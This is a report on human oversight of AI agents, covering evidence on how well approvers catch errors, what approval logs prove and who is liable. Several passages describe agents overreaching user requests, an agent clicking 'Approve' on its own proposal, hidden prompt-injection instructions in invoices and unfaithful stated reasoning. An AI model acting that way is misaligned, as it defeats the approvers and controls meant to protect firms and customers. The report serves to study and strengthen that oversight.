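A reviewer must be able to depart from the automated result, or they aren't deciding anything. However, a company can easily grant that power on paper. Uber's reviewers could presumably have voted to keep a driver's account open, but the appeal court wanted evidence of how they had used their judgment.

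Cases where the reviewer rejected the software's proposal are the hardest evidence to dismiss, but a low number of them can mean that the software is good. If the software gets 2% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, the reviewer should reject about ten proposals in every thousand, and the chance of rejecting none is only about 1 in 23,000. If the software errs once in 10,000 cases, the same reviewer would reject none of a thousand proposals about 95% of the time. To defend a low rejection rate, a company therefore needs to know how often its software is wrong, and it can't learn that from the approvals alone.

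## How often do human approvers catch errors?

A company can measure how many errors its approvers catch by planting some in the work they review. In studies that did this with programmers, doctors, nurses and auditors, participants caught from about one in ten to more than three in four of the planted errors, depending on the task and how they checked.

### People approving an AI agent's actions

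The largest test involved Claude Code, a coding agent that asks its users for permission before it runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

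The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so employees protecting their company's systems might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, since it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on. That decline is the most relevant result for an employee who approves payments all afternoon.

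People did better with everyday actions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one version, 34 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases, and allowed or denied each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, taking about eight seconds per action.

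This estimate is probably generous for payments, because more than a third of the agent's actions were out of bounds, which gave participants frequent reminders to stay alert. Some of the errors were debatable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would welcome. Only 12 let it read recent bank transactions.

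### Why the approval rate isn't enough

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but nearly all the commands may have been safe. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve exactly 97%. Someone who rejected 3% at random would also approve 97%, but would let through almost all the dangerous ones. To tell the two apart, a company has to know how many of the dangerous commands each one rejected.

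The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read some requests more closely than others. But people may also have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a routine command.

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations, but doctors usually override the warnings. Hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians using one hospital record system overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

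Doctors are right to override many of these alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers read the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose types of alert that doctors often override, so the share of all alerts that are relevant may be higher.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In two of the studies, both from intensive care units, doctors overrode roughly nine in ten warnings about drug combinations. Expert reviewers judged 82% of those overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other.

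Alerts differ from agent approvals because the software flags a person's decision. But the arithmetic is the same, and false alarms also lead people to dismiss warnings, as they had with traders at Citigroup.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer from an AI

Approving an agent's proposal is more like reading an AI's diagnosis and deciding whether to accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

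In 48 cases, however, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these, or 64.6%. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so the experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. The result is still a reason for caution about approval screens that show an agent's reasons and supporting documents, because a document that only seems to support a payment may leave an approver more likely to miss an error than no document would.

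*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An agent that has paid invoices correctly for months builds the same kind of trust, though it will probably make far fewer errors afterward.

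Other experiments seem to show a much smaller problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, and they abandoned a correct judgment after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI for diagnosing lung disease from tissue, in which pathologists became less accurate after using the AI in only 0.6% of observations.

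These percentages are low partly because they include cases in which the AI was right. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. This could happen only in the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the rate among those was 35%. The 35% figure is the one to use for approvers because it better measures how well the physicians worked as a safeguard, while the 2.3% figure indicates how much harm to expect from an AI with that error rate.

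### Two nurses checking one dose

Hospitals use a version of maker-checker for medicines, in which a second nurse checks a dose before the first one gives it. At a children's hospital in Sydney, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses independently, without telling each other what to expect. A second nurse completed a check for 93.5% of them, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, which researchers call primed checks, one nurse first told the other something about the dose, such as the name of the drug.

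Mandatory double-checks made no measurable difference to error rates. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses without a complete double-check. These counts include departures from the manufacturer's instructions and hospital procedures, many of them minor. Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because they chose the doses they were unsure about. The researchers only observed the nurses, so other differences between the doses may have affected both comparisons.

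An agent's approval request primes the approver by design, because it shows the payee, the amount and often a reason before the approver has looked at the invoice.

Independent checks have done better in simulations. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (March 2026) reports a simulation in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals had to prepare and give medicines with planted errors. Pairs checking independently caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses checking alone. Only nurses with at least five years of experience benefited. Those with less experience caught more errors alone than as the first of two checkers, a sign of social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share a task. The second check added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

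An earlier trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check. Both trials support a second check, but people are likely to work more carefully in a simulation with observers present than on a busy ward. A review of earlier studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm in practice.

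Records don't show which type of check took place, because two nurses sign either way. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation of children's wards, describes primed checking as "performative at best" and as a way to collect the second signature. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. That reasoning is sensible for most doses, but the same reasoning might lead a clerk to approve a familiar supplier's invoice without opening it.

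### Auditors and payment reviewers

Auditors who review their colleagues' working papers have a task closer to payment approval, and they are trained to find errors. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) cites earlier research in which these reviewers rarely caught more than half of the planted errors. An approver who has 36 seconds per payment would probably do worse than an auditor reviewing the whole file.

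Bank customers can also overlook a changed account number. Innovations Report's *Human error puts online banking security at risk* describes an experiment in which customers confirmed each transfer by copying a password from a text message that also contained the destination account. They did not notice when the account was wrong because they were focused on the password. Approvers may similarly be focused on getting through their queue.

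The closest comparison to supplier invoices is *Better Bill GPT* (2025), which tested people and language models on reviewing law firms' bills, although legal bills require more interpretation than an invoice for pumps. Human review cost more than $4 per invoice, compared with 13 cents or less for the models, and took at least 50 times as long. None of the human reviewers combined low cost with high accuracy. *Better Bill GPT* acknowledges that fatigue from timed bulk work may have hurt their performance, but people who approve hundreds of payments a day also get tired.

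### An example with 300 payments

None of these experiments measured how many wrong payments an employee catches when approving an agent's proposals, so the rates in this example are assumptions. An approver reviews 300 proposed payments in three hours, or 36 seconds each. One percent of the payments are wrong, and the approver catches 30% of those.

| Who checks | Wrong payments that go out each day |
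|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 |
| One approver | 2.1 |
| Two fully independent approvers, each catching 30% | 1.47 |
| Two approvers, the second of whom trusts the first | Almost 2.1 |

Approval rates barely differ between good and bad approvers. If 1% of payments contain errors and approvers never reject a correct payment, an approver who catches every error approves 99% of payments, one who catches 30% of errors approves 99.7%, and one who never looks approves 100%.

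A real second approver would probably fall between the last two rows. Two fully independent nurses who each catch 66.3% of errors would together catch about 89%. The pairs in the 2026 trial caught 77.7%, so they achieved about half the improvement that full independence would bring. If a second payment approver also achieved half the improvement, about 1.8 wrong payments would still go out each day.

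The second approver also adds three hours of work. Even if the two approvers are fully independent, that is nearly five hours for each additional error caught, which may be worthwhile for payments of €1 million but hardly for those of €200.

### What has improved detection

Individual feedback can reduce social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and pairs did better than one person. This was a laboratory task, but a company could apply the idea by telling each approver how many planted errors they had caught.

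Choosing a second checker with different strengths may also help. In an audit experiment, junior staff were better at finding mechanical errors and senior auditors at finding conceptual ones, and mixed pairs outperformed pairs of the same rank. However, Bamber and Ramsay note that earlier research found reviews were less effective when each reviewer looked for only one kind of error.

The evidence is mixed on whether people should form their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that judging first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomized 70 physicians and found no significant difference in overall diagnostic scores between those who judged first (82%) and those who saw the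 AI's opinion first (85%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial performed at least as well as the physicians, so doing well in the trial mostly meant accepting good advice. An approver, however, is needed for when the agent is wrong. Chanda and colleagues' physicians still made some mistakes in such cases, even though they had also answered first.

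Giving approvers fewer and riskier items didn't help in Yan's experiment. In another version, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that were out of bounds. Participants blocked 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, no better than the people who reviewed everything. In a third version, participants wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions it asked about.

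Giving approvers fewer items helps only if they use the extra time on each one. Suppose a program picks out 30 of the 300 payments, including 80% of the wrong ones, and the approver spends six minutes on each. If the approver then catches 70% of the errors among them, about 1.3 wrong payments go out each day, fewer than with two independent approvers, and the check takes half the staff time. If the approver still catches only 30%, about 2.3 go out, more than if one person checked all 300.

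Stronger blocks stop more, whether or not the person reads carefully. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai hospital had flagged in 2024:

| What the software required of the doctor | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a reminder | 0.99% |
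| Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The hospital chose the level based on the problem, so the types of prescription differed between levels. A stopped prescription also wasn't necessarily a wrong one. At the middle level, when a pharmacist was online to review a doctor's reason, the prescription went out if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists ran out of time on 295 of 1,384 prescriptions, or 21%. CMS, by contrast, doesn't let US hospitals treat a doctor's silence as authentication of a record.

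Training and warnings help less reliably. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who had been warned said afterward that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But in a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those whose chatbot gave answers with planted errors still scored significantly lower than those who got correct answers. According to a review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), reminders, feedback and barcode tracking have increased the number of double-checks by nurses, but a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one.

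Planting errors is better established as a way to measure how well approvers catch mistakes than as a way to improve their performance. The planted error must be harmless, as in Anthropic's test, which changed only the text on the screen. It should also resemble the agent's real mistakes, because *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cautions that planted errors can overstate how many real ones people catch. Planting errors frequently can also inflate the catch rate, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

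*Counting the Bandages* also gives a rule for deciding when a company can stop reviewing a type of task. The company divides three by the highest error rate it could accept without review, and carefully audits that many cases. If it finds no errors, it can stop reviewing. A company that could accept one wrong payment in 1,000 would need to audit about 3,000 payments, which is ten days' work from the agent in the example. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no errors in that many payments.

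## Would an AI agent's approval log satisfy these rules?

Planted errors can show how well a company's approvers work, but auditors and inspectors usually begin with the records the company already has. Suppose the company where J. Brandt took six seconds to approve an €18,400 payment to Keller Pumpen has improved its approval log. Each entry now identifies the agent and includes a hash, the digital fingerprint of the proposal. Each field supports one property of a valid approval and leaves something open:

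| Field | Entry | Property it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Proposed 14:02:10, approved 14:02:16, 3 November 2026 | Timing | Whether the payment went out after the approval |
| Agent | ap-agent-03, accounts payable | Independence, in part | Which employee gave the agent the task |
| Proposed action | Pay invoice 20388: €18,400 to Keller Pumpen, account ending 0417 | Sufficient information, in part | Whether the pumps arrived |
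| Approver's login | j.brandt | Identity | Whether Brandt was the person using it |
| Decision | Approve | Intention to approve | Whether "Reject" would have stopped the payment |
| Hash | 9f2c…71ab | Link to the exact thing approved | Whether the bank received the same payment |

The entry contains no information about Brandt's competence. To check Brandt's authority, an auditor would need the list of approval limits that applied on November 3, since the company may have changed them later. The approval time is useful only if the payment system separately recorded a later time for the payment, preferably from a clock the agent can't set.

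The hash is the most valuable addition. If someone changes €18,400 to €81,400 in the stored proposal, the proposal no longer matches its hash. But anyone who can rewrite both can make them match again, so the company should keep the hashes where neither the agent nor its administrators can alter them. To protect the payment as well as the log, the payment system should also compute each payment's hash before sending it and block the payment if the hash differs from the approved one.

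The hash also has to cover the right details. Suppose the proposal names the payee only as supplier 5512, and the payment system looks up the account number when it pays. A fraudster who changes the account after Brandt's approval gets the money, and the hashes still match. Including the full account number in the hash prevents this.

No court or regulator seems to have ruled on a log like this one, so whether it would satisfy each set of rules is a matter of interpretation.

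### A supplier payment at a listed company

Brandt's entry and the list of approval limits together are reasonable evidence that someone with authority permitted this payment before it went out. A company needs such evidence to show that its transactions follow management's authorization.

The entry is much weaker evidence that Brandt compared the invoice with the delivery note, because even with a hash it records only a sign-off.

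Recording which documents Brandt opened would help. The company could go further by having the software ask for a fact that isn't on the approval screen, such as how many pumps arrived. Brandt would have to open the delivery note to find the number, 40, and an auditor could later compare the answer with the note. The agent must not be able to fill in the answer, because Brandt could then accept it without opening the note.

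Questions and rejections are evidence too, but mostly when viewed across many payments, since a routine payment may raise no questions. If Brandt approved 4,000 payments in a quarter without asking the warehouse or a supplier a single question, the auditor should repeat the comparison for a sample of those payments and ask how Brandt did on planted errors.

If the company relies on the agent under COSO's test, it also needs evidence about the agent itself. For AI processes with a significant impact, Emett and colleagues suggest an AI "bill of materials" detailed enough for an audit, with logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins. The sample entry includes none of these.

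### An algorithm change at an EU trading firm

Suppose a coding agent at the Paris brokerage proposes a change to how an algorithm spaces its orders. C. Moreau approves it at 17:40, and the log stores a hash of the new code.

The log comes closest to meeting the rules here, because Article 5 of the European Commission's RTS 6 expressly requires a record of each material software change and its approval. The firm would have to add a plain description of the change, since a hash only identifies the code. The firm would also have to name "the person that has made the change". An AI agent isn't a person, so the safest reading is that the firm should record both the agent and the employee responsible for its work.

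The hash is more useful here than for a payment because software can compare it with the code running on every server. The comparison can catch an incomplete installation like Knight Capital's, though it wouldn't have shown that the old code was dangerous.

As evidence of authorization, the entry is incomplete. It doesn't show that senior management designated Moreau to authorize the change, or that Moreau had test results to look at. RTS 6 also requires:

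- testing in an environment separate from live trading
- before a material update, a test of whether the algorithm still works correctly with the exchange's systems
- a review whose depth matches the size of the change
- notice of changes in the system's functions to the traders in charge of the algorithm, compliance and risk management.

If Moreau approved 400 lines of new code in six seconds, the log entry would be evidence that the required review didn't happen, unless the firm could show that the code had been reviewed earlier. Under Article 4, the firm would still be fully responsible if it bought the coding agent from a vendor, and it must have enough knowledge and documentation of the software it buys.

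### A batch record at a drug plant

At a tablet plant, an agent assembles the record of a finished lot from the machines' data, and M. Osei, a reviewer in the quality unit, clicks "Approve". If the company wants the log entry for that click to serve as Osei's signature on the batch record, the entry has to comply with Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997).

The log doesn't satisfy these rules, because a click in an open session isn't enough. The entry also gives a login instead of Osei's printed name. The word "Approve" might be enough to state the signature's meaning, but it doesn't show whether Osei accepted the record or released the tablets for sale.

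Part 11 also requires the signature to be linked to the record, and the hash helps do that. If an outside vendor runs the log and controls access to it, the log is probably an "open system" under Part 11. The company would then need additional measures where appropriate, such as encryption and digital signatures. The plant must also have determined that Osei has the training for the job.

The company can fix all of this without improving the review, because the agent chose what went into the record. If the agent left out an alarm from 3:12 a.m., the hash would still match, and Osei could sign an incomplete record. Osei needs access to the machines' original data, and the log should show which data Osei compared with the record.

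### What would fill the gaps

| Setting | What the company must show | Sample entry | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Someone with authority approved it in advance | Passes in part | Approval limits on that date; payment system's time stamp |
| Payment | Preparer and approver were different people | Unclear | Name of the employee who gave the agent the task |
| Payment | The approver made the required comparison | Fails | Documents opened, figures compared, questions, rejections, an auditor's re-performance |
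| Algorithm change | When the change happened, what it was, and who made and approved it | Nearly passes | Description of the change; employee responsible for the agent |
| Algorithm change | A designated person authorized it | Unclear | Management's designation; training records |
| Algorithm change | Testing and review came first | Fails | Test reports, reviewer's comments, hash comparison on every server |
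| Batch record | A valid electronic signature | Fails | Printed name, stated meaning, user ID and password |
| Batch record | The quality unit reviewed the record | Fails | Original data opened, discrepancies investigated, reviewer's training |

The table omits the power to refuse because it is best tested in advance. A company can replay actions through its own approval gate, first with Approve and then with Reject, as Deng and colleagues did with public workflows, and keep the results. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the software around the agent.

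### When the agent uses an employee's login

The sample entry is for an agent with its own account. If the agent worked under Brandt's login, the payment system would record Brandt as the person who entered the agent's payments, and nobody could tell from the record which payments Brandt had entered and which the agent had.

A logged approval may also not have come from a person. IMDA points out that agents that operate a computer's screen can scroll, click and type wherever a person could. An agent working in Brandt's browser might be able to click "Approve" on its own proposal, and the log would look the same as if Brandt had clicked it. The company can prevent this by requiring confirmation on a device the agent can't reach, such as Brandt's phone.

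IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The company should tie this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep all the identities in a central register. It should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Knowing which user the agent acted for would show whether Brandt had approved a payment that Brandt had also requested.

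An identity shows which agent acted, but not what it was allowed to do. To record those permissions, developers are working on delegated credentials, which are signed digital statements that let an agent do certain things for someone until a set date, much like a limited power of attorney. A credential might let ap-agent-03 pay matched invoices of up to €20,000 for the accounts department until January 31. The payment system would check the signature and refuse anything outside these terms. Terminal 3's payroll agent works similarly, and its hardware also records the actions it blocks, which is direct evidence that the limits work.

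IMDA's rule of thumb is that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. An employee with a €10,000 limit therefore couldn't authorize an agent to pay €18,400. Without this rule, a company could accidentally get around its own approval limits.

The difficult cases involve several people or several agents. Most login systems assume one individual with fixed permissions. If one employee is allowed to see salaries and another to send payments, an agent that serves both could combine the two permissions, although the company never gave both to anyone. IMDA, citing work by the OpenID Foundation on this problem, also mentions agents that create other agents to do parts of a task. It advises making an agent's authority non-transferable and limited in time, but acknowledges that the technology still has gaps.

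Even a perfect credential proves only that a person set certain limits and that the agent stayed within them, not that the limits were sensible or that anyone checked the invoice.

### Approvals that cover many steps or a changed plan

An agent might ask Brandt to approve the plan "Settle the Keller Pumpen account". The agent then updates the supplier's bank details, pays three invoices and emails a confirmation, so the log contains one approval for five actions.

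Whether that is enough depends on the rule. A listed company may authorize a class of payments in advance, so one approval can cover three invoices if the company has defined the class and its limits. Brandt's approval probably covers only what the plan described, so it wouldn't cover the change in bank details if the plan didn't mention it. Even if the plan did mention it, the company should require a separate approval for that step, because changing an account number is an easy way to steal a payment. Under Part 11, by contrast, Osei would have to sign separately for each record.

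Plans also change for good reasons. Suppose Keller Pumpen billed for 40 pumps at €460 each, and the agent learns after Brandt's approval that only 38 arrived. The correct payment is €17,480, but nobody has approved that amount. The hash will no longer match, so a well-built system should stop and request approval again.

The company could instead let Brandt approve a payment of up to €18,400 to this account for goods received. That would avoid a second request, but Brandt would then be authorizing a system within narrow limits rather than approving one payment, and the log should record that. The software must also discard the old approval when a new one replaces it, which the software in Deng and colleagues' simulated bank failed to do.

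### Agents that explain or check the work

Approvers often read a summary written by the agent whose proposal they are judging. If the agent misreads the delivery note and writes "40 pumps received, matches invoice", Brandt sees no sign of the error. The hash doesn't reveal it either, because it only detects changes made after the summary was recorded.

IMDA warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does. It still recommends plain-language explanations for complicated requests, and describes how Tencent's CodeBuddy provides them. In one example, the tool proposes a database command and explains that it will make a backup without modifying the original. Only someone who can read the command can check this, which is a good reason for IMDA's advice that approvers need expertise in the subject.

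For payments, ordinary software could take the amount from the invoice and the quantity from the warehouse system and show both next to the agent's summary. Brandt could then see 38 in one place and 40 in another.

A company might also have a second agent check the first, which can improve quality. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's framework, uses a language model and numerical scores to judge its agent's answers to security questionnaires. If an answer doesn't pass both checks within three attempts, the system ends the process. Emett and colleagues list comparisons between independent AI models as one way to validate AI output.

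But different names in the log don't make two agents independent. If they run on the same model, they may misread the same invoice in the same way. An invoice could also contain hidden instructions aimed at AI systems, and both agents would read them.

At a listed company, a checking agent could count as an automated control if the company tested it and could prove it worked. It probably couldn't be the second person in a bank's maker-checker control, and the FDA has ruled out using an agent as the second person for drug production steps.

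### Authorizing the agent within limits

A listed company doesn't need a person to approve each payment, so the company in the payment example could let its agent pay matched invoices within limits. For example, the agent could pay up to €20,000 per invoice and €400,000 a day, provided the supplier's bank details haven't changed in the past 30 days.

If 285 of the day's 300 payments meet these conditions, an approver with three hours has 12 minutes for each of the other 15.

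The company would keep different records for this kind of authorization:

- who approved the limits, and on what date
- which version of the agent and its instructions the approval covers
- what tests showed about its errors within those limits
- which payments the system blocked or sent to a person
- when the authorization expires, and which changes end it earlier.

The payment system should enforce the limits. IMDA prefers such fixed controls to instructions in an agent's prompt, which the agent may not follow.

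IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company headquartered in Singapore, divided the work of its own IT support agent by how serious an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic:

| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
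| 30% | Accounting codes, faulty connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | People only |

The division is sensible overall, but a listed company should be careful with access requests. It can withdraw an employee's access to the payment system in seconds but may not recover a payment the employee has already released. The person confirming the agent's action also asked for the access.

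Some actions need individual approval even if the agent stays within set limits and has never made a mistake. A surgeon must sign each oxycodone prescription, a designated person at a trading firm must release a blocked order, and a drug plant's quality unit must approve or reject each batch.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is advisory and doesn't override the financial or medical rules, but it covers approval logs in unusual detail.

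IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and it counts payments as irreversible. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason before the person approves or rejects the action. That would address part of what auditors find missing in a sign-off, if the approver writes the reason instead of pasting in the agent's.

IMDA suggests that, unlike the Shanghai hospital's prescribing software, the system refuse an action by default if the approver is unreachable. A log that records these default refusals also shows that silence never counted as approval.

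Companies should make it impossible to delete records of an agent's failures. They should also look for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If an approver rejects nothing while others with similar work reject 2%, the difference is worth reviewing, though it could be due to chance or easier requests.

IMDA also wants companies to define which changes trigger a new review, including model updates, new tools, different business conditions and worse performance. A reworded prompt might need only a light review, while a new model might need a full one. With these records, an auditor could tell whether the agent that acted in November was still the one the company had authorized in June. But for a trading algorithm or an accounting control, even a small change to the prompt could alter the agent's behavior enough to require new testing.

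### Signed payment mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases by AI agents. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version. Its central element is the mandate, a signed digital record of what the user has authorized.

Suppose a shopper wants an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The purchase would work roughly like this:

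1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate that names the shoes, the acceptable shops and the budget.
2. A separate screen, which AP2 calls the Trusted Surface, shows the draft to the shopper. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The shopper approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandate.
3. When the price drops, the shop signs a statement of the exact items and total.
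4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate that contains a hash of the shop's statement.
5. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures, the hash and the shopper's conditions before they complete the purchase.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the shopper is available at the time of purchase, they can approve the exact order. That approval authorizes an action, whereas the open mandate authorizes a system. Unlike many approval logs, AP2 records the two kinds of authorization separately.

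This would be much better evidence than Brandt's log entry. The price comes from the shop's signed statement, so the agent can't misquote it. Other companies check the hash before any money moves, and an agent without the right key can't use the mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the grounds that preventing prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over an agent, is infeasible. It recommends the shortest workable expiry time, and a sample mandate lasts one hour.

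There are several weak points:

- *Who signs.* AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key in place of the shopper's. The mandate then proves that the provider vouches for the shopper's consent, which is weaker evidence in a dispute with that provider.
- *Repeated use.* An agent must not use one open mandate for a second purchase while the first is pending. The payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so this protection depends partly on the agent's own software.
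- *Delegation.* The current version doesn't cover agents that pass a mandate on to other agents.
- *Attention.* AP2's specification says the verified records can be evidence of what the user "saw". They show what the screen should have displayed, and the shopper may have approved it without reading.

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group known for its work on replacing passwords, announced plans to develop standards for agents' logins and payments. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed a related system called Verifiable Intent. The alliance wants services to be able to verify who authorized an action, under what conditions and with what limits.

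A company could adapt signed mandates for supplier payments. They would strengthen the evidence of Brandt's identity, of the limits on the agent and of the link between approval and payment. An auditor would still have to ask whether Brandt compared the invoice with the delivery note.

### What financial regulators said in 2026

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop. On that view, the record of who set an agent's limits would deserve at least as much attention as the record of who approved each action.

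In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the British regulator worries most about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed. Firms must determine which of these activities need the regulator's permission. An employee's logged approval presumably can't replace that permission, which has to come from the FCA.

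A global financial watchdog made the most practical suggestion for logs in October, when it said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval (Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). An approval log lists only the actions that reached the approval gate, so an auditor can't use it to find a payment that bypassed the gate. If the company has a written rule that every payment above €10,000 needs approval, the auditor can check each such payment on the bank statement for a matching approval.

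## Who is liable when an approved action goes wrong?

Suppose the €18,400 that J. Brandt approved in six seconds went to a fraudster. Keller Pumpen never sent the invoice, and the account ending 0417 belongs to somebody else. The approval log lists Brandt but not the manager who bought the agent and expected Brandt to approve hundreds of payments a day. Critics suspect that approval logs exist to put the blame on someone like Brandt.

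Whether that is true depends on the kind of blame. This is roughly how the consequences fall under US and UK rules:

| Consequence | The firm | A senior officer | A licensed professional | The person who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory penalty | The usual target | In UK finance, for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach | A broker's supervisor, for poor supervision; a doctor, through a licensing board | Possible in UK finance, unusual elsewhere |
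| Civil damages | The usual payer, even when an employee was careless | Seldom | A doctor, for malpractice | Possible, but few could pay |
| Criminal liability | Possible | For US food and drug violations, even without knowing about them; for knowingly false certifications | Mostly for knowing wrongdoing | Mostly for knowing wrongdoing |
| Discipline or dismissal | Imposes it | Possible | Possible | The most exposed |

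Brandt's main risk is losing the job. A regulator has to prove its case against Brandt, but most US employers can dismiss an employee for almost any reason.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The UK makes senior people in finance personally accountable for the areas they manage. The regime has applied since 2016 and was a response to the financial crisis, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for not taking the steps the regulators could reasonably expect, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

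Suppose an AI agent at a London bank calculates refunds, a clerk approves them, and thousands of customers get too little. The regulators could look up which senior manager was responsible for refunds, then ask how the bank had tested the agent, how many refunds the clerk had to approve each hour, and what the manager did when customers complained. They couldn't answer these questions from the clerk's approvals. If the log showed that the clerk had spent six seconds on each approval for months, and the manager had never looked at it, the log would be evidence against the manager.

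The regulators have already used the regime over a failed IT project. In 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly for not ensuring that the bank had enough evidence that its IT supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that an AI agent works could face the same criticism.

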